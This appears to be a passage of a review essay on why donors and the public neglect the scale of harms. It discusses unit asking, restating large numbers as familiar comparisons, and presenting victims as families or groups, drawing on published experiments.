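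One rival to the consistency account is anchoring, in which people's judgments drift toward a number they have just considered. Simple anchoring fits the original experiment badly. People who heard only one question offered about $15 for one child or $18 for 20 children, so a pull toward the first amount should have left the group's gift unchanged or lowered it slightly. The gift rose instead, so something besides anchoring must have pushed it up.

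Anchoring may still affect how much people give to the group. Suppose a donor would offer $10 whether the first question concerned one child or five, and then multiplied that amount to reach a gift for a class of 20. The donor would give $200 after the question about one child, but only $40 after the question about five. Moche and colleagues found the reverse in Study 5. Averaged over both class sizes, people gave $93 after naming an amount for one child and $174 after naming an amount for five (p = 0.007). Few of them can have been multiplying a first answer that ignored the number of children. They may have named more for five children and then added to that amount, although a few very large gifts also inflated the higher average (SD = $890).

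Another possibility is that thinking about a single child arouses sympathy that carries over to the group. The original appeal included a photograph of one child. Moche and colleagues removed it for half the participants in Study 1, and the effect of unit asking did not change significantly. They concede that this can't rule out a role for identifiable victims, because the photograph itself had no effect on donations. But people who had answered a unit question reported no more sympathy or distress than other participants, which counts against the idea that they gave out of stronger feeling.

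Asking about one person first may raise donations only because any preliminary question makes people more generous. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues distinguish their method from the foot-in-the-door effect, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. Yet in the cancer appeal, Moche and colleagues also raised donations with a question that didn't mention a unit. Among people who got no unit question, those who first rated their feelings about the children gave $49 and those who donated first gave $35. Among people who got the unit question, rating feelings first made no significant difference ($75 against $82). If the two kinds of question worked in separate ways, combining them should have raised donations further. Moche and colleagues think that comparing one child with 20 makes feelings matter less. The same result would also appear if either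 question alone prompted people to take the request more seriously and adding the other had no further effect.

### One project or two

Three experiments with 3,442 Americans cast doubt on the idea that being asked twice is enough. Participants imagined working for an aid organisation and rated projects to treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in Congolese villages. They scored each project from 0 to 100 on importance, priority and worthiness of funding, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

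In the first experiment, people who had already rated a project for one or three patients in another village gave a four-patient project 67 points. Those who had not rated a smaller project gave it 72. The researchers suspected that four patients were too few, or that combining adults and children had disrupted the effect. In the second experiment, they increased the group to 20 and made some groups all children or all adults. For those groups, rating a smaller project first still lowered the score, contrary to expectation. A project for 20 children, for example, scored 76 after a one-child project and 82 without one. For groups that combined adults and children, rating a smaller project first made no difference.

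The third experiment changed only how the two questions were related. Some participants again rated a one-child project in one village and a 20-child project in another. Others thought about one of the 20 children first and then rated the project for all of them, as in the kindergarten appeal. The 20-child project scored 87 when both questions concerned the same children, 82 when people rated only the group project, and 80 when the questions concerned separate projects. The last two scores did not differ significantly.

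The two-project version also asked a second question but did not raise support, which suggests that a second question is not enough on its own. People who have just backed one village may feel that they have done their part or used up some of a limited budget. People asked first about one child in the group have not yet spent anything on anyone outside it.

However, the effect returned only in the ratings. The researchers also asked for the highest acceptable cost of each project, which is closer to what a policymaker decides. In the third experiment, unit asking did not significantly raise that amount, even with a single project. The answers were very noisy, since few people know what a village health project should cost.

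Johnson and Finkel (2023), in *Stated-preference tradeoffs between regulatory costs and benefits*, did find an effect on amounts of money in a policy setting. They asked Americans how much the country should spend to prolong 100 lives, and asked some of them about prolonging one life first. Those participants gave higher amounts for the 100, even though nothing indicated that the one person was among them. Respondents may have thought of all 101 people as fellow Americans and so as a single group. The whole country would also have borne the cost, so respondents had less reason to feel that their first answer had used up the money.

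### Twenty children or two hundred

Most of these experiments used a single group size, so they can't measure the slope. People in the original experiment gave $49 to 20 children after a unit question, and others offered $15 for one child. Comparing these amounts would give an elasticity of 0.40 instead of 0.06, but only the $49 includes the boost from the unit question, and that boost may be a general increase in generosity rather than a response to the number of children.

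Moche and colleagues avoided this problem in Study 5 by telling some people that the kindergarten had 20 poor children and others that it had 200. Without unit asking, the mean gift rose from $39 to $75 (p = 0.24), an elasticity of 0.28. With unit asking, it rose from $63 to $204 (p < 0.001), an elasticity of 0.51. Only the second increase was statistically significant, so they conclude that unit asking makes people more sensitive to the number in need. They also mention an unpublished study in which Hsee and co-workers compared 10 children with 100 and reached the same conclusion.

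The evidence from Study 5 is weaker than it looks, because the control groups, who never saw a unit question, were probably sensitive to the number of children. On average, they gave $36 more to 200 children than to 20. The p-value of 0.24 for this difference appears to come from a test that assumes the same spread of answers in every group, but the standard deviation was $931 in one unit-asking group and only $50 and $200 in the two control groups. Using the control groups' own standard deviations, with roughly 495 people in each group, the difference is nearly four times its standard error.

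Moche and colleagues also found that the dollar gap between the large and small kindergartens was significantly wider after unit asking (p = 0.015), but a wider gap need not mean a steeper slope. Unit asking multiplied gifts to the small kindergarten by 1.6. If it had done the same for the large one, the mean there would have risen from $75 to $121, and the dollar gap would have widened while the elasticity stayed at 0.28. The observed mean was $204, and only the $80 or so above $121 suggests a change in slope.

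Four answers of $10,000 among 495 people could account for about that $80 in the mean, and would produce a standard deviation of roughly $900, close to the one observed. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the rise in elasticity at 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.44, but that interval is too narrow if a few huge answers dominate. Study 5 is therefore compatible with either a substantial change in slope or almost none.

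Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, tested the slope more directly. They ran four studies of donations with 2,045 people, using statistical methods suited to answers with a few very large values. They also introduced sequential unit asking, which adds intermediate steps, so a donor might say what they would give to one child, then to five, then to ten, and finally to all 20. They found no evidence that people gave more when the final group was larger, with either the ordinary or the sequential version. Donations jumped once, by an amount that did not depend on the group's size. The sequential version raised more money than the ordinary one in three of the four studies, so it is promising for fundraisers.

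Maier and colleagues then ran a fifth study with 537 people, using contingent valuation instead of donations. Answers rose with scope however the question was asked, so people didn't need unit asking to be sensitive to scope. Valuations and donations may differ because people answering a contingent valuation question judge what an outcome is worth, while donors decide how much to contribute to it and may see no reason to give more to a larger appeal. But the results of Baron and Greene's 11 experiments were generally inconsistent with the idea that people neglect quantity because they treat a valuation as a contribution or want the warm glow of taking part.

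On balance, unit asking raises hypothetical donations, and probably real ones, but nobody has shown convincingly that it changes the slope. The four studies by Maier and colleagues deserve more weight on this point than Study 5, because their conclusion is less likely to depend on a few very large answers. They don't prove that the slope stays exactly the same. But if unit asking raises donations to every appeal by the same amount, larger disasters will receive no greater share of donations than before.

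### An experiment that would decide it

To separate level from slope, researchers would have to vary the group size independently of whether they ask about one child first, and show each person only one group size. The simplest design has four conditions, in which people hear about either 20 or 2,000 children, with or without the question about one child first. The researchers would then compare elasticities rather than dollar gaps. They would also commit in advance to analyzing the answers on a logarithmic scale or by their medians, so that four people could not determine the result.

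A wider range of group sizes reduces the number of participants needed. In the koala experiment, answers had a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. With that much variation, a comparison of 20 and 2,000 children would need about 100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 in elasticity. A comparison of 20 and 200 would need nearly 400 in each, because the same change in slope produces only half as large a difference on the logarithmic scale. Study 5 was large enough by this standard, and Moche and colleagues have made its data public, so reanalysing them could settle much of the disagreement at little cost.

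Two more groups, one for each number of children, could answer an unrelated question, such as one about their feelings, before donating. If they gave as much as the unit-asking groups, the effect would not depend on asking about one child. The test would be better with real donations, and a charity could run it honestly by describing either one school or the whole district it serves. Both real fund-raisers in the original research used a single group size.

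### Pricing one unit and multiplying

Some charities go further and let donors buy units. On ShareTheMeal, an app from the World Food Programme, donors see that feeding a child for a day costs €0.70 and choose how many days to fund. Diederich, Epperson and Goeschl (2023), in *How to Design the Ask?*, compared such schemes with ordinary requests for money in an online experiment with 8,673 participants and found that well-designed ones raise significantly more. But a unit price changes several things at once. Donors learn what their money buys, can give only whole units, and choose a number of units instead of an amount of money. They still aren't told how many children are hungry, so higher donations are again a change in level.

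Charity experiments by Caviola and co-workers showed that a figure such as lives saved per $1,000 can be as hard to judge as a total. Governments can avoid relying on anyone's sense of scale by asking people to value one unit and having an analyst do the multiplication. *Beyond ordinal scales* (Fischer, 2025) describes how health economists do this with the disability-adjusted life year, which combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. If averting one such year is worth $100,000, a policy that averts 1,000 of them is worth $100 million. Multiplying this way guarantees an elasticity of 1, regardless of how the public would have valued the policy as a whole.

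Fischer wants economists to treat animals the same way. If improving one chicken's welfare by a set amount for a year is worth $1, then doing so for 1,000 chickens is worth $1,000. This only makes sense if welfare comes in units that an analyst can add up, but most existing welfare scales only rank conditions from better to worse. Critics can also object that with such units, enough mild, lasting stress will always equal a short period of agony. Fischer replies that benefit-cost analysis is so entrenched that leaving animals out of it would not help them.

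Multiplying a unit value doesn't remove insensitivity to scale if people's answers about the unit are also insensitive to scale. Sund and Svensson (2017), in *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, surveyed 1,400 people in Sweden about health improvements, measured in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health. Willingness to pay did not rise with the expected size of the improvement. Suppose people will pay $1,000 whether the gain is 0.05 or 0.1 of a year. A researcher who asks about the smaller gain will value a full year at $20,000, and one who asks about the larger gain will value it at $10,000. Any policy based on the result will then depend on the researcher's arbitrary choice of which gain to ask about. *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective*, an experiment in the Netherlands, found the same problem with health gains, though payments for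 a broader measure of well-being did seem to rise with the size of the gain.

The wording of the question can determine whether people value each life more or less as a programme grows. In an experiment with 600 Americans, some people said how much the country should spend on regulations that would prolong 10, 100 or 1,000 lives. Others saw costs of $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion and said how many lives would justify them. In both versions, answers generally changed less than tenfold when the number in the question changed tenfold. As a result, the value per life fell with the size of the programme when the question started from lives, and rose when it started from costs. For example, someone who would spend $100 million on 10 lives and $500 million on 100 lowers the value per life from $10 million to $5 million. If someone instead thinks that 10 lives would justify $100 million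 and 50 would justify $1 billion, the value per life rises from $10 million to $20 million.

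## Explaining large numbers through familiar comparisons

Someone who thinks saving ten lives would justify a $100 million regulation, but saving fifty would justify a $1 billion one, may not grasp how much larger $1 billion is. Some researchers think people often ignore scale for this reason, and that the remedy is to translate large numbers into smaller or more familiar terms. Translation helps people remember and estimate numbers, but there is much less evidence that it makes them care more about larger harms.

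### Millions, billions and trillions

People can't respond differently to two numbers they can't tell apart, and an emotional photograph or a second disaster for comparison won't help them distinguish the numbers. Even people who deal with large sums for a living confuse them. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) cites an interview in which President Biden put the cost of a Central American initiative at almost $800 billion, when the true figure was $750 million.

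Four preregistered experiments tested whether Americans distinguish large sums better when the sums are restated as small ones. In two of them, people saw the prices of eight government programmes for three seconds each, then ranked the programmes by price from memory. A perfect ranking earned a $5 bonus. Eight programmes make 28 pairs, so someone guessing would get about 14 in the right order.

| Task | Unit used for restated prices | National totals | Restated prices |
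|---|---|---|---|
| Rank eight programmes from memory | Dollars per person | 17.9 of 28 pairs correct | 19.2 of 28 pairs correct |
| Rank eight programmes from memory | "Capitol domes" | 18.3 of 28 pairs correct | 19.9 of 28 pairs correct |
| Choose which of two programmes to fund | Dollars per person | 63% chose the cheaper | 69% chose the cheaper |

A capitol dome is a made-up unit of $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol, so a $1 billion programme costs 50 domes. People aren't used to thinking in capitol domes, but expressing amounts in them helped about as much as expressing them in dollars per person. The benefit therefore can't depend entirely on familiar units or on people seeing their own share of the cost.

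The funding task is closer to a real decision. In half of the pairs, the two programmes had the same purpose and the same effectiveness grade, so the cheaper one was the better buy. Although people saw both prices together, they did better when the prices were restated, which suggests that a comparison alone doesn't make very large numbers easy to use. The improvements were modest, and people with better number skills did better in either format.

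In the remaining experiment, 392 people each saw one proposal for Covid relief and rated how effective it would be from 0 to 100. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about a payment of either $1,200 or $24,000 to each taxpayer. The larger sum was 20 times the smaller in both cases, but it raised the rating by only about 10 points for the national package, compared with 36 for the payment. The experiment did not isolate the effect of translation, because giving every American $24,000 would cost about $8 trillion, far more than the $2 trillion package, and because people could judge $24,000 against their own rent and wages.

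It is less clear why smaller numbers are easier. Psychologists often suggest that people perceive numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, so they notice ratios more than absolute differences. For example, $2 and $4 seem further apart than $1,002 and $1,004. But dividing two prices by the population doesn't change their ratio. A $3 billion programme costs five times as much as a $600 million one, just as $10 is five times $2. If perception were exactly logarithmic, converting prices to amounts per person wouldn't make the difference between them easier to notice. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that the perceived size of numbers must grow more slowly than a logarithm, perhaps because people perceive large numbers much less precisely.

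A simpler explanation is that people remember the digits and forget the unit. Someone who remembers "600" and "3" but forgets which was in millions will rank the programmes the wrong way round. People are less likely to make this mistake with "$2" and "$10". If this is the main problem, newspapers could avoid much of it by writing $600 million and $3,000 million.

### How to build a comparison

A perspective sentence briefly restates an unfamiliar number as a ratio, a rank or a familiar quantity. The Marketing Society's *The power of context* gives examples from research at Microsoft. Three hundred million firearms is about one for every person in the United States, a million people made homeless in Honduras is about 12 per cent of the population, and 400 feet is about the height of a 40-storey building.

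To build a comparison, a writer picks a reference quantity, divides the number by it and rounds the result. The choice of reference can greatly change the impression the number gives. In *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?*, Chaganty and Liang (2016) tested a program that generates such comparisons, using a sentence that put average annual deaths from seasonal flu at 36,000. The program's three best suggestions were a quarter of the deaths in the world on one day, five times the deaths in the United States on one day, and a third of Microsoft's employees. The table restates the same toll in several ways, treating it as a figure for a US population of 325 million.

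| Kind of comparison | 36,000 flu deaths a year, restated | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Change of unit | One death every 15 minutes | 525,600 minutes in a year ÷ 36,000 |
| Ratio to the population | One American in 9,000 | 325 million ÷ 36,000 |
| Ratio to all US deaths | Five days' worth of deaths in the country | 36,000 ÷ US deaths per day |
| Ratio to all deaths worldwide | Six hours' worth of deaths in the world | 36,000 ÷ world deaths per day |
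| Rank | More deaths than murder causes | Compare annual totals |
| Familiar object | Almost enough people to fill Fenway Park, Boston's baseball stadium | 36,000 ÷ about 37,000 seats |

All of these comparisons are true. A vaccination campaign would probably choose the stadium or the death every 15 minutes, while someone opposed to spending more on flu would prefer one American in 9,000. The six hours' worth of deaths makes flu look trivial because it compares one disease in one country with deaths from all causes worldwide. The same effect appeared in the refugee-camp experiment, where saving 4,500 people seemed less beneficial when the camp was larger.

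Chaganty and Liang's program gave its three suggestions nearly equal scores (0.67, 0.64 and 0.60). They trained it on people's votes for which descriptions were most useful for understanding a number's scale. A description can be useful in this way and still make a harm seem larger or smaller than it should.

### What readers remember and estimate

*Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) tested perspective sentences that crowd workers wrote for numbers in news articles. In three randomized experiments with more than 3,200 people, readers who saw these sentences were substantially better at recalling the numbers, estimating quantities they had not read about, and noticing when the researchers had altered a figure. Noticing errors is the best evidence of understanding, because someone can memorize "300 million firearms" as a phrase but needs some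 idea of how many guns a country could contain to doubt a figure of 30 billion.

Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, then tested which comparisons work best, in experiments with more than 1,000 people. They compared the areas and populations of countries with those of American states. They chose the states in several ways, including one that aimed for the smallest error and one that considered the reader's background, and all of them made people's estimates more accurate. The benefit remained six weeks later, whereas the experiments on side-by-side comparison measured responses only in a single sitting.

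The best comparisons use a well-known reference and need little multiplication. The blog Decision Science News (2018), where Goldstein described the results, gives the example of a country with "roughly the population of California". This description works better than "roughly 10 times the population of Oklahoma", even for readers from Oklahoma, although the two are about equally accurate.

If readers are wrong about the reference, they will also be wrong about whatever the writer compares with it. Americans underestimate the areas of nearly all states, and they still underestimated the areas of countries after learning which state was about the same size. Someone who thinks California has 20 million people, about half the true number, will think the same of Poland when told that the two have similar populations. But a reader who halves every population can still see that one country has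 three times as many people as another.

Avoiding multiplication could harm sensitivity to scale more than using it, because each number then needs a different reference. Suppose a newspaper compares one death toll with a full Fenway Park and another with the population of Boston. Both are easy to picture, but few readers will realise that the second is about 18 times the first. Calling the second toll "18 Fenway Parks" is clumsier but makes the ratio obvious. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues used a fixed unit for every programme, which is probably the better approach when people need to compare risks.

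Readers may also like comparisons that don't help them. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) reports that people rated a tool by Hullman and co-workers that compared weights and sizes with everyday objects as helpful, but it did not reliably make their estimates more accurate. Comparisons worked better in *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), which compared the effects of treatments with familiar differences, such as the height difference between people of different ages. These analogies reduced misunderstanding about as well as a precise statistic.

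Rounding a number can also make it easier to remember and calculate with. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,047 people three news extracts containing six numbers. Some read, for example, that a university had accepted 28,752 of 41,282 applicants, and others that it had accepted 30,000 of 40,000. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 per cent of the precise figure, even for people who had seen only the rounded one. Those who read rounded figures still recalled 68 per cent of the numbers correctly, against 49 per cent for those who read precise figures. When people calculated something from memory, such as the percentage of applicants accepted, the gap was wider, at 60 per cent against 27.

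Rounding also reduced the largest mistakes. Some people remembered 40,108 as 4,000 or 400,000, and errors of 100 per cent or more were half as common among people who read round numbers. But Nguyen and colleagues chose figures that stayed within 10 per cent of their true value when rounded to one significant digit. Rounding 1,450 deaths to 1,000 would leave out almost a third of them. Two digits are safer, and in follow-up surveys most people were happy with two or three. Round numbers can also look like guesses. Nguyen and colleagues recount how surveyors who measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded it.

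### Generating comparisons automatically

Chaganty and Liang's program generated comparisons for large numbers by combining facts from a list of 142. One comparison for the $131 million that Madrid paid for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was the cost of employing everyone in Texas for a lunch break. The best predictors of whether people would find a comparison useful were which facts it contained and how naturally they fitted together. Similarity to the topic of the article containing the number was a poor predictor, partly because so many of the candidate comparisons used unfamiliar facts.

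Later researchers used a language model to match comparisons to the text. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, tested this against two simpler methods on sums of money from the *New York Times*. For a $100 million cut to the US military budget, the methods produced these comparisons:

- about $0.30 per person in the United States, by dividing by the population;
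- about the cost of a high-end private jet, from a list that crowd workers had suggested and checked;
- about 0.01 per cent of the military budget, from a database of more than 4,000 quantities that the language model searched for a relevant match.

Sixty-two people then acted as editors and decided which comparison, if any, to add to each article. They chose the per-person figure 24 per cent of the time, the language model's suggestion 24 per cent and the crowd workers' suggestion 17 per cent, and added nothing in the remaining cases. They chose the per-person figure more often as the sums grew. Simple division was thus as popular as a much more elaborate system, but the study did not measure what readers would learn from the comparisons.

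Goldstein and two co-workers have since used open data to generate comparisons suited to particular places. Generative AI can also help write them. *Beyond Numbers* (2024) used interviews with design experts and 138 published analogies to identify the choices a designer has to make. Software can now produce far more comparisons than anyone needs, but somebody still has to check them, because readers who need a comparison to understand a number are unlikely to notice a mistake in it. Chaganty and Liang themselves describe NASA's $17 billion budget as 0.1 per cent of the US budget, when it was closer to 0.5 per cent.

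### Does understanding lead to concern?

Better understanding can change decisions when people already care about the result. Larrick and Soll, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that people made better choices about fuel efficiency when they saw gallons per 100 miles instead of miles per gallon. Replacing a 10-mile-per-gallon car with a 20-mile-per-gallon one saves five gallons every 100 miles, while going from 25 to 50 saves only two. Drivers already want to save fuel, so they only need to see which change saves more. But a reader who feels nothing about a distant famine may still feel nothing after understanding the death toll.

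In their review, *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, the psychologist Ellen Peters and co-workers recommend three strategies: doing the arithmetic for readers, presenting numbers in ways that suit how people process them, and giving numbers emotional meaning, so that readers can sense how good or bad they are. A perspective sentence can easily achieve the first two without the third, as when readers learn that Poland has about as many people as California but don't care any more about Poland.

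Tests of recall and estimation can't show whether concern has changed. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues measured both accuracy and funding choices, but in separate experiments with different people, so it is unclear whether the people who understood the prices better also chose differently. In addition, choosing the cheaper of two equally good programmes shows thrift, not concern for more victims.

*Numeric social-media posts engage people with climate science*, by Peters, Markowitz and colleagues, reports an experiment with 212 people. Describing the consequences of climate change with figures such as "90%" instead of words such as "almost all" made people feel worse, trust the message more and be more willing to share it. Among more than eight million posts by climate scientists on Twitter and 17,000 posts and comments on Reddit, numbers were associated with up to 31.7 per cent more sharing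 but 5.2 per cent fewer likes. Numbers can therefore increase concern, but the experiment compared them with words for roughly the same quantity, so it doesn't show whether 90 per cent worries people more than 9 per cent. Scientific American's *Numbers Are Persuasive—If Used in Moderation* warns that despair may stop people from acting on what they share, and recommends suggesting something feasible to do.

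The choice of reference may also affect attitudes. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that statistics had a stronger effect on attitudes when the message framed them locally. Local figures may matter more to readers, but they leave out most of the victims of a global problem.

Difficulty with large numbers can't fully explain insensitivity to scale, because people also neglect small ones. People who saw only one number offered no more for 200 polar bears than for 100, and students in Jerusalem gave less to eight sick children than to one, though eight is easy to understand without a comparison. Many donors still split their money between two charities after learning that one was a hundred times as effective as the other. Familiar comparisons are likely to help most with millions and billions, and even there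 they may remove only one of several obstacles.

### When a true comparison makes a harm look small

Comparisons can also reduce concern. One of Cao and colleagues' participants had thought $2 billion was an outrageous amount to spend on housing athletes, but after seeing how much the country routinely spends on athletes, they could understand why people might not find it wasteful. Another participant thought a figure of $400 per person would help readers see how large a sum was.

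Dividing by the population makes sense for costs, because taxpayers share them. It works less well for deaths. People can use a one-in-9,000 chance of dying from flu to judge their own risk, but it makes 36,000 deaths sound like almost nothing. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues warn that smaller numbers may also change how people see a programme's benefits. A $3 billion programme that saves 3,000 lives costs an easily grasped $10 per person, but its benefit becomes one hundred-thousandth of a life per person, which sounds worthless.

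Making a risk look smaller is sometimes right, because people overestimate some risks. Peters and co-workers list correcting such overestimates among the benefits of giving numbers. The comparison should suit the decision. Someone deciding whether to get a flu vaccine needs to know their own risk, while a government deciding how to spend its health budget needs to know how many deaths it could prevent in total and what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

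Human extinction is unusual because its death toll is easier to understand as a share than as a number. Eight billion people would fill Fenway Park more than 200,000 times, which is no easier to imagine, but readers already understand what "everyone" means. The probability of extinction is harder to convey, and comparisons between AI and an unsafe aircraft are meant to make that probability familiar, not the number of deaths.

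## Presenting many victims as one group

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues think people neglect scale mainly because numbers affect behavior only when they arouse feeling, and people feel most readily for a single, coherent object, such as one child. If so, the remedy would be to present many victims as a single unit, such as a family or a herd.

### Why a number may need a feeling

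Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Compassion Fade* (2014) that people usually judge how bad something is by how bad it feels. Information that arouses no feeling means little to them, so they ignore it when deciding. Feeling depends on attention and mental images, and one hungry child is much easier to picture than eight. People also try to form a detailed, consistent impression of an individual, but process a collection of strangers superficially. Sympathy should therefore be strongest for one victim and may start to weaken with the second.

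This account can also explain why people neglect scale when the numbers are small, which difficulty with large numbers cannot. In an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich, people who saw photographs of pandas did not give significantly more for four pandas than for one.

Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether people give less to two victims than to one. They asked 208 Swedish students to offer up to 70 kronor to a hungry girl called Rokia, a hungry boy called Moussa, or both. Students offered an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the pair. When 168 other students gave real money, the difference was smaller, at 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for the pair, and was significant only in a one-sided test. In another experiment, 107 students looked at one, two or eight children while electrodes measured activity in the cheek muscle used to smile. Muscle activity and donations both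 fell as the number of children rose, with donations going from 24.9 to 23.4 to 21.3 kronor.

These results link giving with pleasant feelings, but they don't show which causes which. In the real-money experiment, students decided what to give and then rated their feelings about donating, not about the children. Giving generously may have made them feel better about donating.

The same researchers also asked 559 students in Oregon to choose between two plans for a toxic train derailment. One carried an even chance of 60 or 40 deaths, and the other an even chance of 150 deaths or none. About half chose the riskier plan. When its better outcome was the death of one named engineer, shown in a photograph, only 34 per cent chose it, although its expected deaths had risen only from 75 to 75.5. One student explained that a specific death "made it seem all too real". But many students had liked the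 riskier plan because it might cause no deaths, and an anonymous death would also have removed that possibility.

Numbers can influence people in ways other than through feeling. Unit asking raises donations without raising sympathy, and people often respond to numbers when they see two cases side by side. Västfjäll and colleagues accept that slow reasoning can override feeling, but think people seldom make the effort.

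### Eight strangers or a family of eight

*Lost in the crowd* defines entitativity as how far people see a collection of individuals as a single, coherent unit. In *More for the Many*, Smith, Faro and Burson (2013) found that people donated more to children in need who formed a family than to children with no stated connection. In one experiment, six children attracted far larger donations when the appeal called them siblings. People also gave more for endangered animals that appeared to move in unison. The animal result is useful because moving in unison changes only how the animals look, whereas a family differs from six strangers in other ways. Its members share a home, for instance, so a donor may expect help for one to reach them all.

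Västfjäll and colleagues extended the family experiment to groups of different sizes. They randomly showed 131 Swedish students one child, several strangers in separate photographs, or a family in a single photograph, and asked for a hypothetical donation.

| Who needed help | Mean offer (kronor) | Positive feeling about helping (0 to 5) | Rated need (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 31.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
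| Two strangers | 25.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Eight strangers | 20.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Family of two | 32.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Family of eight | 32.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The average offer for eight children was 60 per cent higher when they were described as a family than when they were strangers. Between one child and eight, elasticity was −0.22 for strangers and almost exactly 0 for a family. The family of eight received no more than the family of two or the single child. Presenting the children as a unit led students to treat the group as one person, regardless of how many children were in it. The estimate is imprecise because each version had only about 26 students. The published test results imply an elasticity between the two families of about −0.3 to 0.2, far below the value of 1 that would indicate a proportional response.

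It is also unclear whether the students' feelings led them to offer more. They offered 7 kronor more to the family of two than to two strangers, although they felt hardly any better about helping the family. They also thought the family of eight needed more help than the eight strangers, perhaps because they imagined one poor household with eight children to feed. Giving more to people in greater need is sensible, whether or not the donor sees them as a unit.

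In a large disaster such as a famine, grouping victims by household still leaves a charity with thousands of families to present. The charity could describe a whole country as one victim, but if people offer the same amount to a family of two as to a family of eight, they may also offer the same amount to a country of two million as to one of eighty million. Likewise, humanity as a whole might arouse no more concern than a single nation. Researchers could test this by varying the number of families as well as their size.

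### Judging the group as a whole

People judge victims more extremely when the victims seem to form a unified group. *More for the many* reports that perceived unity increased concern and the money given for victims with good traits, but reduced both for victims who shared bad traits. According to *Lost in the crowd*, people pay little attention to differences within a unified group and generalise more readily from one member to the rest, so a bad impression of one can spread to all.

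Appeals for refugees or prisoners run this risk. *From Statistics to Individuals* (Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Australian news coverage, which argued that showing migrants in crowded boats rather than alone made them seem less human and more threatening. People already tend to see minorities, rivals and outsiders as more unified.

Stressing the group can also make its members seem less like individuals. Waytz and Young (2011) found that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. In *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, Garinther (2021) tested wording that draws attention to the members instead. Students rated their sympathy at 79 out of 100 for "20 employees who compose a small company" and 69 for "a small company".

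The same change of wording made no significant difference to hypothetical donations for refugees in two preregistered experiments with 763 students. Students offered about $17 out of $25 whether the appeal concerned one refugee or a group of 15 or 20, so there was no compassion fade to reverse. The wording also didn't change how unified the refugees seemed, so the experiments couldn't properly test whether perceived unity increases donations. Students who saw the refugees as more unified did offer somewhat more (correlations of 0.24 and 0.29), but sympathetic students may have given higher ratings in general.

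### The number saved or the share saved

Seeing victims as a group can make people care less about how many of them survive. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference*, asked 30 undergraduates to compare pairs of programmes, such as one that would save 14 of 17 people and one that would save 15 of 175. A stick figure or similar symbol stood for each person or animal at risk. Some students saw the figures arrive separately from different directions, and others saw them march in together. All the students then saw the same final picture and rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer saving more lives) to 1 (strongly prefer saving a larger share). The average rating was 0.34 when the figures arrived separately and 0.56 when they arrived together.

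In a second experiment, 50 undergraduates judged which programme was morally obligatory, and marching again shifted their answers toward the larger share. The shift was greatest among students who said the issue was close to their core moral values.

Bartels and Burnett propose that people who see a group care about the group's fate, which saving 15 of 175 barely changes, while people who see 175 individuals notice that 15 of them will live. Both experiments were small, and the animations changed perceptions only modestly. On a scale from −3 (distinct individuals) to 3 (a tight group), people rated the marching figures at 1.84 and the separate ones at 0.86, so even the separate figures looked more like a group than like individuals.

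The appeals that drew larger donations to families asked people to help the whole family, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result. Presenting victims as one group may therefore help a charity that can rescue all of them but hurt one that can rescue only a few. Presenting victims as individuals looks more promising for making a government's choices follow the number of lives saved.

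### Drawing every victim as a person

Some designers try to make readers feel compassion for the people in a chart, or help them, by drawing a separate mark for each person instead of a bar for the total. Researchers call charts with this aim anthropographics. "U.S. Gun Deaths", by the design studio Periscopic, has a line for each victim and shows how they died and how many years of life they lost.

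Experiments comparing such charts with ordinary bar and pie charts have had disappointing results. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, conclude from earlier research that these charts have a very small effect on helping. Chauvergne and colleagues call the results mostly inconclusive, and *Seeing Identity in Data* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed.

One possible reason is that a dot reveals nothing about the person it represents. Chauvergne and colleagues say there is no strong evidence that adding basic details helps either, so they built a virtual-reality display with much richer details. In one version, users start with a bar chart of women killed in France in 2022. As they zoom in, the bars break up into squares, one for each victim, and the squares turn into life-sized figures. Users can walk among them, read about each death and enter a panoramic view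 of the neighborhood where it happened. So far the researchers have only run a qualitative study, which can show how people describe the experience but not whether it makes them give more or become more sensitive to scale.

Bartels and Burnett's experiments suggest that drawing each person isn't enough to make viewers see individuals, because both groups of students saw one figure per person and only the figures' movement differed. Seeing individuals is harder when there are more victims. At one dot per pixel, a million victims would fill about half of a standard high-definition screen and look like a gray patch. In virtual reality, a visitor can meet only a handful of victims, whether there are a hundred or a hundred thousand.

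### Limited attention or suppressed emotion

Slovic and co-workers think feeling fades because people cannot attend closely to many victims at once. Cameron and Payne proposed instead that people can feel for many victims but suppress the emotion when they expect it to lead to expense or distress. If attention is the limit, an appeal should offer one clear image, but if people are protecting themselves, it should make caring seem less expensive or distressing.

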